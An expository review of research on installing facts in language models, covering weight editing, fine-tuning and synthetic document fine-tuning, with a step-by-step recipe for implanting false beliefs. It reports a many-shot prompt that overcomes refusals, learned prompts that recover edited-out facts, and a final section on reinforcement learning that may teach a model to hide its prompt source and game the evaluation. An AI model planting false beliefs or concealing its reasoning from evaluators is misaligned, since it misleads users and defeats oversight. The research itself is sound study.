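ROME and MEMIT use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit, on the assumption that a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J predicted correctly. For each fact, it compared the strength of the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit there.

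At layer 6, ROME's usual choice in GPT-J, the correlation between causal tracing results and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13. It was close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Some layers are better to edit than others, but causal tracing did not identify the best one for a particular fact.

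The layer a fact is traced to also depends on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris to layer 12 with the prompt "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", to layer 16 with "is in the middle of", and to layer 20 with "remains the most iconic structure in".

A likely explanation is that every layer adds to the same running vector, so a strong enough push towards Rome in one layer can outweigh what other layers add about Paris. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) instead chooses layers by their gradients, which estimate how a small change to a layer's weights would affect the old and new answers. Tracing may still be a useful guide in some models. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the correlation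 between tracing results and editing success across layers was 0.98 in one model but 0.33 in another.

### Damage from repeated edits

An operator who keeps a chatbot up to date must make new edits every week. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another, average success under the realistic test fell to 9%. ROME and MEMIT scored 0.2% or less on every model, while fine-tuning one layer averaged 40.5%. The models also lost most of their ability to answer unrelated questions. MEMIT did best when it made all the edits in one batch, but none of the methods tested at different batch sizes exceeded 30% for 1,000 edits.

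AlphaEdit lasts longer. Suresh and Hariharan made up to 10,000 edits in batches of 100 and measured success on the exact questions.

| Model | After 2,000 edits | After 5,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

Suresh and Hariharan do not know whether GPT-J's strange recovery is real or an evaluation error. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU exam questions fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by the end. The edited models also wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, even though their probability scores matched the published ones. The researchers could not determine whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused this.

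*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) attributes the damage to the growing total change in W. For methods that ignore earlier edits, the paper proves an upper limit on this change that grows in proportion to the number of edits. For methods that take earlier edits into account, such as AlphaEdit, the limit grows with the logarithm of that number. Going from 100 edits to 10,000 multiplies the first limit by 100 and the second by about 2. These are worst cases, so the actual change may be smaller.

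When a method edits all the facts in one batch, the limit does not grow with their number. Liu and colleagues obtain the same result from edits that arrive one at a time. They keep a running matrix, A, of the preserved keys and all edited keys so far. For each new fact, with key k and value v, they add λkkᵀ to A, where λ sets how much new facts count, and then compute

new W = W + λ(v − Wk)kᵀA⁻¹

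After every step, W is the same as if all the facts so far had been edited in a single batch, apart from rounding errors. In their comparison on Llama 3 8B, batch editing still worked after 10,000 edits, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after 2,000. AlphaEdit failed earlier than Suresh and Hariharan found, which may be due to the number of facts in each batch.

Other 2026 methods also keep working over long sequences of edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) found that several successful methods share a normalisation step that keeps the changes bounded. The model collapsed when this step was removed, but with the step in place, early edits made later ones more stable. *HiEdit* (2026) selects different layers for each fact, and its examples from Llama 3 8B are still sound after 20,000 edits.

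Edited models do worse on harder tests. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) measured how well they could use their new facts while following instructions. Llama 3.1 8B, edited with the paper's own method, scored 67.3% after 20 edits and 59.2% after 40. A claim that a method supports thousands of edits is therefore of little use to an operator unless the method was tested on tasks like the chatbot's own.

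### Whether edits survive fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a model for a new task after editing it. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared 50 edited facts with 100 facts that GPT-2 XL had learned in its original training. They then fine-tuned the model on one of four kinds of unrelated material: web text, other facts, film reviews or instructions with answers. The model recalled about 80% of the learned facts both before and after this fine-tuning, but it lost many more of the edited ones. Facts edited with ROME or MEMIT were lost most often, except when the new material was a list of facts in a similar format.

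*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of 254 combinations of model, editing method and training. The table shows some of its results for 1,000 edits. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed.

| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
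|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

Fine-tuning generally erased facts written with AlphaEdit more easily than facts written with MEMIT. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of AlphaEdit's projection, which confines new facts to directions that the preserved facts do not use, so fine-tuning can overwrite those directions without harming the performance it is meant to improve. The same training destroyed most edits in Llama 2 but left nearly all of them intact in GPT-J, so an operator has to test the edits again after each round of fine-tuning.

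The studies disagree about whether freezing the edited layers protects an edit during fine-tuning. Wen and Zhang found that it helped. When they edited layer 1 and fine-tuned only the layers after the 40th, the model kept edited facts as well as learned ones. But Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning only the unedited layers erased more edits than fine-tuning every layer.

The position of the frozen layers may explain the conflict. An edit depends on the key that earlier layers compute and pass to the edited matrix. If fine-tuning changes those layers, "Eiffel Tower" may produce a different key, and the edited matrix may no longer return "Rome". Freezing the first 40 layers kept the key the same, while training every unedited layer would have changed it. An operator who wants to keep an edit should therefore probably freeze the earlier layers along with the edited one.

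### Recovering the old answer

A model edited to answer "Rome" may still contain the original answer, "Paris". Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, tested this on three models and five editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. They found that a learned prompt could often recover the original answer without further changes to the weights. A soft prompt recovered about 80% of the facts in the test, and a prompt made of ordinary tokens recovered 49%. None of these facts were used to learn the prompts, so the answers must have come from the edited models.

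The same approach also raised the recall of facts in unedited models by 54% relative to ordinary questions, so some of the recovery may come from a general improvement in recall rather than from reversing the edit. A hidden trace of the old fact is mostly harmless when an operator only wants to correct an outdated helpline number. But if the operator has to remove someone's private information, that information may still be in the weights even if the edited model passes every ordinary test.

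## Fine-tuning a model on new facts

In fine-tuning, unlike in weight editing, the training process determines which weights change. The operator supplies only the training text, but needs either a copy of the weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning. Whether the model learns a fact or only a particular wording of it depends largely on that text.

### Why one sentence is not enough

Suppose an operator trains a model on "The Eiffel Tower stands in Rome". Training changes the weights to lower the loss, which for a text of n tokens is

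loss = −log p(token₁) − log p(token₂ | token₁) − … − log p(tokenₙ | token₁, …, tokenₙ₋₁)

The last term of the loss falls when "Rome" becomes more probable after those exact words. The loss has no term for the model's answer about the nearest airport, or for what it writes after "Rome's most famous landmark is". These outputs may still change, because they depend on the same weights.

Repeating the same sentence in training adds little, because each step raises the raw score of "Rome" in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the word's current probability. The increase is proportional to 0.9 when p is 10%, but to only 0.01 when p is 99%. Once the model has memorised the sentence, another copy changes the score very little, while a new sentence in which "Rome" is still improbable raises it by nearly the maximum amount.

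Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that a model fine-tuned on a fact stated in one order may fail to recall it in the other. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed the film "A Journey Through Time", and gave 30 wordings of each. When the training text put the description before the name, the largest model gave the right name 97% of the time when given the description, but the right description only about 0.1% of the time when given the name. The 30 wordings didn't help, because they all had the same order. Models can easily reverse a statement that is in the prompt.

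Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of these people and tested them on the other half. Models trained on one biography per person could reproduce the text but answered only about 10% of the questions correctly. Models trained on five biographies per person, with varied wording and sentence order, answered about 97% correctly.

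Both findings have held up, with qualifications. The reversal problem is milder in today's large models. GPT-5, as described earlier, recalled only somewhat fewer of its stored facts when the questions were reversed. Well-known facts usually appear on web pages in both orders, but an operator's training text will include both only if someone makes sure of it. Experiments with larger models have since shown that varied wording matters more for some uses of a fact than for others.

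### Having a model write the training text

Few operators could write thousands of varied texts about one fact, so researchers have language models write them. In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (2024), Yang, Band and colleagues tried to teach Llama 3 8B the contents of 265 books, about 1.3 million tokens. Training on the books themselves lowered its score on multiple-choice questions about them from 39% to 38%. The researchers then had a GPT-4 model list the people, places and ideas in each book and write about how they were related. Training on 455 million tokens of this material raised the score to 56%. This gain was about 80% of what the model gained from searching the books while it answered. Each doubling of the amount of generated text added roughly the same number of points.

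The books mostly added to what the model knew. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) uses generated text to install facts that may contradict it. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, described a general procedure, and Slocum and colleagues developed it further. For the Eiffel Tower it works like this:

1. The operator writes several paragraphs about a world in which the tower stands in Rome, including who built it there and why. Without this account, the documents would contradict each other on everything the bare fact leaves open.
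2. A language model lists kinds of document that might mention the tower, such as guidebooks, news reports and engineering papers. It then plans specific documents of each kind and writes them. The variety keeps the trained model from learning one phrase.
3. The language model criticises and rewrites each document, to remove contradictions, vague references to the fact and leftover placeholders.
4. The operator puts the same short marker at the start of every document and adds an equal number of ordinary web pages. Both measures are there to stop the trained model from mentioning the tower in unrelated answers.
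5. The operator trains a finished chat model on the mixture, with a loss that covers every token of the text except the marker. This is how models learn from documents in their original training. Chat training usually covers only the assistant's replies.

Slocum and colleagues trained on 40,000 generated documents of about 500 tokens each and 40,000 web pages, using LoRA, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning. Generating the documents cost about $80 per fact with one of Anthropic's small models and $16 with one of OpenAI's.

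### Which steps matter

An error in the original work gives some evidence about the first and third steps. Wang, Griffin and colleagues reported that revision substantially increased the model's acceptance of the new fact. They later found that their program had not shown the account of the fictional world to the model writing the first drafts, so the drafts were sometimes inconsistent. After they fixed this, revision helped only modestly. Most of the original gain had apparently come from making the drafts consistent with the account.

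Slocum and colleagues reached a similar result by starting with poor documents and improving one feature at a time. Consistency and clear statements of the fact helped a great deal, while realism mattered much less. It made no difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. A second round of revision did not help and may have done slight harm.

One experiment tested the effect of variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing how many different prompts produced them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original account. Training on paraphrases worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions about the fact, but much worse for tasks where the fact mattered only indirectly. Paraphrases may therefore be enough for an operator who only needs the right name in reply to a plain question, but a model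 that plans a weekend in Rome probably needs the varied documents.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, vary their generated documents systematically by combining each document type with six styles, three lengths and four ways of treating the fact. A text can state the fact outright, elaborate on it, mention it in passing or take it for granted. A restaurant review that assumes readers know the tower is in Rome gives the model practice in using the fact.

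Generated text can also be less varied than it looks. In *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) found the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times in documents they had generated at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety. They gave the generator random names and a list of things to avoid.

The number of documents matters most for implausible facts. In tests by Slocum and colleagues, training typically began to instill a new fact at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. For more plausible facts, training repeatedly on a smaller set worked as well as using 40,000 documents once. For one blatantly false claim, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered success on open questions from 80% to 50%, even with the same amount of training. An operator can get an early indication of the difficulty by giving the model, before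 fine-tuning, a choice between the true and false versions. The probability it assigned to the false version explained nearly 60% of the variation in success on most measures.

Wang, Griffin and colleagues found that synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) could install all but the most implausible facts in models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The replication *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* reported similar scores using 10,000 documents saying that honey spoils. Generated documents also taught models about real events after their knowledge cutoff as well as real articles did, and sometimes better, which may be more useful to most operators.

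Whether documents are the best format is less clear. *From Style to Facts*, a large study of Google's Gemini 1.5 models, found that training on questions and answers carried over to new questions much better than training on articles. Slocum and colleagues found that invented chats worked as well as documents, but only when the loss covered the user's messages as well as the replies. The two results may differ because a single article about an event trains a model much less effectively than thousands of varied documents. *From Style to Facts* also found that models had difficulty using new facts in multi-step reasoning, and that numbers can be harder for models to retain than categories. A helpline's new telephone number is therefore a poor candidate for fine-tuning, but it is easy to put in a prompt.

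Denials are also risky in training text. *Negation Neglect* describes models that fail to learn negations, so documents stating that a helpline has not moved, or that the Eiffel Tower is not in Paris, might strengthen the association they are meant to negate. Describing only the new situation is probably safer.

SDF can also hide a fact by teaching a false version of it. Wang, Griffin and colleagues trained a model on false information about four dangerous subjects, then used a prompt with 400 examples to overcome its refusals. The model almost always gave the false information. This protects the fact better than an instruction not to reveal it, because a user who overcomes the refusal still doesn't get the truth. The researchers did not establish that the true information had been removed from the weights, and they note that a little more fine-tuning can often recover information after other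 unlearning methods.

### A fact that comes up too often, or not often enough

Training on thousands of documents about one subject makes a model more likely to bring up that subject. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on a false story about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy, the model could cite Relyvrio as an example. After training without the marker and web pages, the models' internal vectors also contained traces of the trained subject, even when the models were processing unrelated web text.

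Without the marker, training rewards the model for starting many texts with the tower. The marker is left out of the loss, so the model instead learns to write about the tower after the marker, which no user will type. The documents still teach the location, and the web pages give the model practice at writing about other things. Together, the marker and web pages removed most of the unwanted mentions with little effect on whether the models accepted the fact, although the trained models still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original did.

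Højmark and Scheurer had the opposite problem. Their models could state the new facts when asked but did not use them in later tasks. To get the models to use the facts more readily, they dropped the marker and, in some experiments, the web pages. They also made the documents more like the tasks. If the model was going to rewrite code in a particular programming language, for instance, a document about that kind of job worked better than one about regulation in general.

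An operator therefore has to choose between the two errors. A public chatbot should seldom volunteer an installed fact, so the marker and web pages are worth keeping. Someone should still test whether the fact affects the tasks where it matters.

Training a chat model on plain documents can also damage how it ends its replies. In Apollo Research's experiments, gpt-oss-120b could trail off into random tokens or text resembling a web page in 2% to 10% of its outputs. Kimi K2.5 had almost no such failures.

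### Hallucination and invented things

Fine-tuning a model even on true facts can have side effects when those facts are new to it. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted simple factual questions by how reliably Google's PaLM 2 model could already answer them, then fine-tuned copies of the model on different groups of these questions.

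The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and its other answers got worse as it learned them. After fully learning a set of only unknown facts, it answered 26% of the test questions correctly, compared with 43% after training on facts it had partly known. On questions it used to answer reliably, it got 56% correct, compared with 98%. Stopping the training early limited the damage because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then, so stopping early doesn't help an operator who wants to teach the model those facts.

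One explanation is that training a model to state things it has no basis for may also teach it to do so when it meets other unfamiliar questions. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found evidence for this in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. Models' answers to unfamiliar questions resembled the answers given to unfamiliar questions in the fine-tuning data. If those training answers were "I don't know", the models tended to say that instead of guessing.

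SDF surrounds each new fact with explanation, which might be expected to help, but a later test found a related problem. Nutter and colleagues (2026) devised a way to measure whether a model can tell real things from fictional ones. The software asks, for example, whether the Ondari River is real or fictional, begins the reply with "It is", and compares the probabilities of the two possible next words:

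p = p("real") / (p("real") + p("fictional"))

Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B by SDF, each on one false fact, and applied this test to the copies and to the original model. The table gives the average value of p.

| What the question is about | Original model | After SDF |
|---|---|---|
| Real rivers, companies, people and so on | 94.6% | 96.3% |
| Famous fiction, such as Hogwarts | 0.2% | 6.3% |
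| Names the researchers had invented | 0.8% | 34.3% |

The gap between the models' acceptance rates for real and invented things shrank from 94 to 62 percentage points, almost entirely because the trained models accepted more of the invented ones. The invented names were unrelated to the installed facts. Such a model may be more likely to describe a medicine or a treaty that doesn't exist, though the test measured only its choice between two words. Each copy trained on 10,000 documents, and Sutradhar and Roger mention no web pages in these runs, so the full procedure might do less harm.

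Ordinary ability tests can miss this. The trained copies did about as well as the original on three standard benchmarks of knowledge, science and arithmetic. Wang, Griffin and colleagues also found little loss of ability, but Højmark and Scheurer measured a drop on two benchmarks in some of their models. An operator should therefore test the model on invented names as well as on standard benchmarks.

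Despite these drawbacks, developers already use the method on commercial models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses it to shape Claude's behavior, with documents about how the model should behave rather than false claims about the world.

### Rewarding accuracy in general

Developers can also train a model to be more accurate without choosing which facts to teach it. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had a model write several answers to each question. A program split each answer into claims and checked them against Wikipedia, and the researchers trained the model to prefer answers with a larger share of correct claims. The trained model, which had seven billion parameters, made 58% fewer factual errors in biographies and 40% fewer in answers to medical questions than Meta's own chat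 version of Llama 2. A second version of the method used the model's own confidence instead of checking claims against Wikipedia.

Other training also rewards abstention. In *TruthRL* (2025), Wei, Yang and colleagues gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues propose stating this scoring rule in a prompt, with the threshold at 50% in this case, whereas *TruthRL* uses it to train the model. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, which gave no credit for declining, the method reduced hallucinations by 28.9%.

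This kind of training mostly teaches a model which of its possible answers to give. It can make "Paris" more probable when the model already gives that answer some probability, or replace a guess at an unknown mayor's name with "I don't know". It is poorly suited to teaching the mayor's name, because the model is rewarded only if it happens to produce the right answer. SDF can teach the name, but it either leaves the model's general tendency to guess unchanged or increases it.

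SDF and factuality training can work against each other. If SDF has taught a model that the tower is in Rome, factuality training would penalise the model for saying so, and enough of it might undo the change. The same would happen to a true update if the reference used for checking was out of date, since the model would then be rewarded for giving the closed eating disorder helpline instead of its replacement.

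### Political facts

Governments also care which facts a model states. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and companies to screen and retrain models to prevent illegal content. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each.

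BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. DeepSeek's replies were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

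Pan and Xu considered several innocent explanations. One was that the Chinese models were less capable, but then they should also do badly on less sensitive subjects, where the gap between them and the American models was much smaller. Another was that the training data included censored Chinese web pages, but then the models should give much fuller answers in English. They did refuse less often in English, but that difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The argument against the second explanation is weaker, since a model can carry what it learned from Chinese text into its English answers.

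ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate among the Chinese models and was the only one released before the rules took effect. This is consistent with regulation affecting refusal rates, but ChatGLM also came from a different company and had different training, and Pan and Xu caution that their study cannot establish a cause.

It also cannot show how much of the difference lies in the weights. Fine-tuning on refusals, a hidden system prompt or separate software that blocks replies could each produce the same text on a user's screen. According to the Chinese regulator's account of a 2025 enforcement campaign, which Pan and Xu quote, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, while other companies improved the software that recognises and blocks sensitive content. Even the false description of Liu Xiaobo could be an ordinary hallucination by a model whose training data hardly mentioned him.

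Controlled experiments avoid this problem by changing only the training. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal or conservative conversations and found that the political shift was weaker on questions further from the training subjects, although it still affected a later task involving gender bias. Researchers could partly isolate the cause of refusals in a Chinese model with public weights by running it on their own computers with no system prompt or outside filter. Any remaining refusals would have to come from the weights, but separating the effect of censored web pages from that of deliberate fine-tuning would still require the developer's training records.

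## Prompting, weight editing and fine-tuning compared on the same facts

Users usually cannot tell whether an odd answer came from the prompt or the weights. Researchers can separate the two by installing the same fact in copies of a model with different methods and asking each copy the same questions. Slocum and colleagues did this with prompting, weight editing and synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF).

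The comparison measured belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. Belief depth has three parts: whether the model uses the fact in related tasks (generality), keeps it when challenged (robustness), and represents it internally as it does true statements. "Belief" is shorthand for these properties, which researchers can measure without deciding whether a model really believes anything.

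### The facts and the three methods

The comparison used 24 false facts. Nine were egregious, such as the claim that Western intelligence agencies invented the Berlin Wall. Five were subtle technical falsehoods, such as the claim that children dream only in black and white until age three or four. Five concerned events before the model's knowledge cutoff, such as a 2022 vote in which Kansans supposedly removed abortion rights from the state constitution, when in fact they rejected the change. The last five concerned events after the cutoff.

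One of the egregious false facts was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (232°C) instead of 350°F (177°C). In the full account of this false world, they also use frozen butter and add vinegar and boiling water to the batter.

The main model was Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, and each copy received one fact. For prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible. The researchers kept the one that worked best when the model read the true and false accounts side by side and had to say which was more likely. This prompt did better than pasting in the false account, with or without 20 example exchanges.

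The researchers used AlphaEdit for weight editing. It accepts only short facts with a subject and an object, so they split each account into single-sentence claims and had another model rewrite every claim in that form. For SDF, they followed the procedure described in the previous section.

Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer matched the true or the false version, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. The results therefore cover only clear answers, so a method that often produced vague ones could look better than it was.

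### Using the fact in other tasks

Three tests measured generality. In the first, the model did a practical job in which the fact mattered, such as writing code for a smart oven. In the second, it answered a question that involved a consequence of the fact but didn't mention the fact itself, such as which safety rules a commercial bakery needs for its ovens. In the third, it made a rough estimate several steps removed from the fact. For example, what bakeries spend on maintenance depends partly on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

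Prompted models and models fine-tuned on synthetic documents (SDF) consistently used the new fact in practical tasks unless it was egregiously false. Both also applied it when reasoning about consequences and making estimates. AlphaEdit, a weight-editing method, mostly failed. For example, one false fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci numbers. When asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology, the prompted and SDF models recommended it and cited the invented research, while the AlphaEdit model gave balanced advice and never mentioned the research.

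A model can mention a fact without relying on it, though. In another example, the three models estimated the tuition income of American degree programmes that combine psychology and finance. The SDF model estimated $66 million. The prompted model mentioned the Fibonacci effect but estimated $23 million, almost the same as the AlphaEdit model's $23.4 million. One example proves little, but a judge that looks for signs of the false fact might give too much credit for a passing mention.

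AlphaEdit's poor results also have a narrower explanation than a general weakness of weight editing. A claim as short as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment. If the claim includes more context, the vector that AlphaEdit edits also carries information about the rest of the sentence. The method may still be adequate for replacing one name with another, but it is not suited to an account with many connected parts.

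Results on events after the cutoff are weak evidence for any method. The real events were surprising, so the unedited model often already treated the false version as plausible. The unedited model also declined to answer about half of the plain questions on these events, while the fine-tuned model declined 20%.

### Defending the fact

Differences between the methods appeared when the researchers challenged the models. In one test, they used a system prompt to tell the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In the second, the model had to find the errors in a text that contained the implanted fact. In the third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the fact over four turns.

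In all three tests, prompted models often abandoned the fact, while SDF models usually kept it unless the fact was egregious. When told that it had learned something false, the SDF model still answered that the Kansas amendment had passed, while the prompted and AlphaEdit models correctly answered that voters had rejected it. In the debate, the SDF model defended its answer with details from the documents, such as high turnout in rural counties. The prompted model apologised and conceded that its story had problems, but did not fully retract it.

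With egregious facts, a model could pass one test and fail another. The SDF model that learned an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and varied how long it reasoned, up to about 1,200 tokens. None of their methods for lengthening its reasoning consistently weakened the implanted facts, and the model switched between the false claim and the true one while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one reply about cakes, it acknowledged that 350°F is common advice but chose 450°F.

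A model could produce these results by role-playing, so the researchers also told an unedited model to pretend that the false account was true. It gave the false answer to plain questions, but did so much less often when told to scrutinise its reasoning. When a false answer would cause real harm, it also abandoned subtle falsehoods and false events more readily than the SDF model did. SDF therefore has a different effect from an instruction to pretend, although the SDF model could in principle have learned to role-play more persistently.

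In their shorter summary, Slocum and colleagues write that the results suggest "prompting does not truly change a model's underlying beliefs". But the first challenge is not an equal test of the methods, because a prompted model can follow an instruction to disregard other text in its context, while a model trained with synthetic document finetuning (SDF) has no such text to disregard. The debate is closer to what a chatbot faces from its users.

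As described earlier, users can argue models out of learned facts, not just prompted ones. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) found the smallest of six ordinary models extremely compliant. Researchers would have to challenge both kinds of fact with equally good arguments to find out how much weaker prompted facts are than learned ones.

### When a search result contradicts the fact

SDF facts held up much better against argument than against documents that contradicted them. In one experiment, the model appeared to run a web search that returned a full account of the truth, which substantially reduced its belief in the implanted fact. When the unedited model received a search result supporting the falsehood, it accepted the false account about as readily, for most kinds of fact, as the SDF model had accepted the true one. Both models evidently gave great weight to sources that looked authoritative.

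The same account had the least effect in the system prompt, more in a user's message, and the most as a search result. An operator whose chatbot retrieves documents may therefore do better to add a correction to those documents as well as to the system prompt. Anyone who fine-tunes a fact into a chatbot with web search has to expect search results that contradict it.

Combining the methods did not reliably help. Adding the persuasive system prompt to an SDF model slightly strengthened subtle facts and those about events before the cutoff, but significantly weakened egregious ones.

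### What the internal vectors show

To examine how the models represented the facts, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vector, h, at the end of a statement and calculates

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Training adjusts w and b so that the probe separates ordinary true statements from false ones. The researchers then applied the probe to the implanted facts. A method succeeded if the probe classified the implanted false statement as true and the original fact as false.

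Both prompting and SDF made most facts resemble true statements, though not the most egregious ones. On this test, a good prompt changes more than the words of the reply. But when the system prompt also told the model that it had learned something false, the prompted facts lost more of that resemblance than the SDF facts did.

In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction in the vectors that could reveal the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B. The test also included 20 subjects about which they had implanted nothing. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. The probe detected most implanted falsehoods but missed all the SDF facts about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

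Detection does not prove that the model represents the fact as false. The probe relied partly on a feature related to how normal or surprising something is, and the generated documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. The researchers included implanted true facts so that the probe could not just recognise generated text. When they left those out, the probe detected more of the false facts.

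### Training a model to accept facts from its prompt

SDF needs a new training run for each fact or set of facts, while a prompt takes effect at once. Sutradhar and Roger tried to combine the advantages of both by training one model to treat text inside a special tag in its system prompt as its own knowledge.

Each training example had a fact in the tag, followed by a document written as if the fact were true. The loss covered only the document. The researchers included some true facts so that the model would not learn to treat tagged facts as false. They also included ordinary requests with an empty tag or an irrelevant fact. They then tested the model on facts that were not in the training examples.

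Their main measure, the belief rate, is the share of answers that act on the fact without naming the prompt as its source, even in the written reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, this rate on simple questions rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. A line through the last two points is

belief rate ≈ 0.65 + 0.105 × log₁₀(number of training facts / 100)

Each tenfold increase in the number of facts therefore adds about ten percentage points. This trend must eventually slow, since it would otherwise pass 100% before a million facts. An appendix gives lower rates for answers that never cited the prompt, about 54% after 100 facts and 76% after 4,000. The main figures may therefore include some answers that cited it.

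The trained model could do calculations with a fact it had just read. When given a tag with the false claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, it calculated that the company was 28 years old in 2023. A version based on OLMo 2 7B defended the same claim by inventing a 2006 rebranding that had supposedly misled people about the company's origins. Such invented details could mislead users more than the original false claim.

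On consequences and estimates, the method did almost as well as training a separate SDF model for each fact, except for facts about events after the cutoff. In practical tasks, the model trained with this method cited the prompt much more often than the SDF models did. It was also weaker when a user objected. In the main push-back test, the single-fact SDF models did better than both the trained model and the original model. In another test, with 80 facts, the user asked whether the fact was accurate, then said twice that reliable sources contradicted it. The trained model asserted the fact throughout in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

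The 0.6% probably understates what prompting can do, because the original model received one bare sentence in an unfamiliar tag rather than the best of 20 persuasive prompts. A conversation also counted as a failure if the model rejected the fact in its first answer, so the figure does not show whether the model abandoned the fact or never accepted it.

Some evidence suggests that the method will be harder to apply to larger models. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, Qwen3.6-27B acted on the fact in about 90% of cases, but in at most 20% of cases did it do so without citing the prompt. It had mostly learned to follow the tag. The method did less damage than ordinary SDF to the model's ability to recognise invented things. Qwen3-8B gave invented names an average probability of 11.6% of being real, about a third of the figure after ordinary SDF.

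### Why rewarding the measured behaviour weakens the evidence

To stop the model from citing its prompt, Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it acted on the fact without citing the tag or system prompt, and 0 otherwise. The belief rate rose on most tests, and the share of facts that survived two objections rose from 47% to 55%, but the reward was almost the same as the measure used to evaluate the model.

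Suppose that in 100 answers, a model treats a fact from its prompt as its own knowledge 20 times and merely plays along 70 times. If it cites the prompt in 63 of those 70 answers, the measured belief rate wrongly includes the other 7 and comes to 27% (20 + 7). Reinforcement learning could teach the model to hide the source, so that it cites the prompt in only 7 of the 70. The measured rate would then be 83% (20 + 63), although the model treats the fact as its own no more often than before.

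In one setting of the early experiments, the model scored 100% by writing almost no reasoning, which left it little opportunity to mention the prompt. Requiring at least 200 characters of reasoning didn't solve the problem, and 17% of the answers that earned the reward were not genuine examples of the intended behaviour. The final version used a different safeguard, but good scores still cannot show whether the model has changed what it accepts or only what it writes.

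The researchers therefore added a measure that the reward did not include. They used the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's internal vectors into the words they point towards, to count how many of the top ten words at each layer were terms such as "false" or "mistaken". In the original model, the count just after a fact in the tag averaged 0.53 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. After training on the documents, the averages were 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones.

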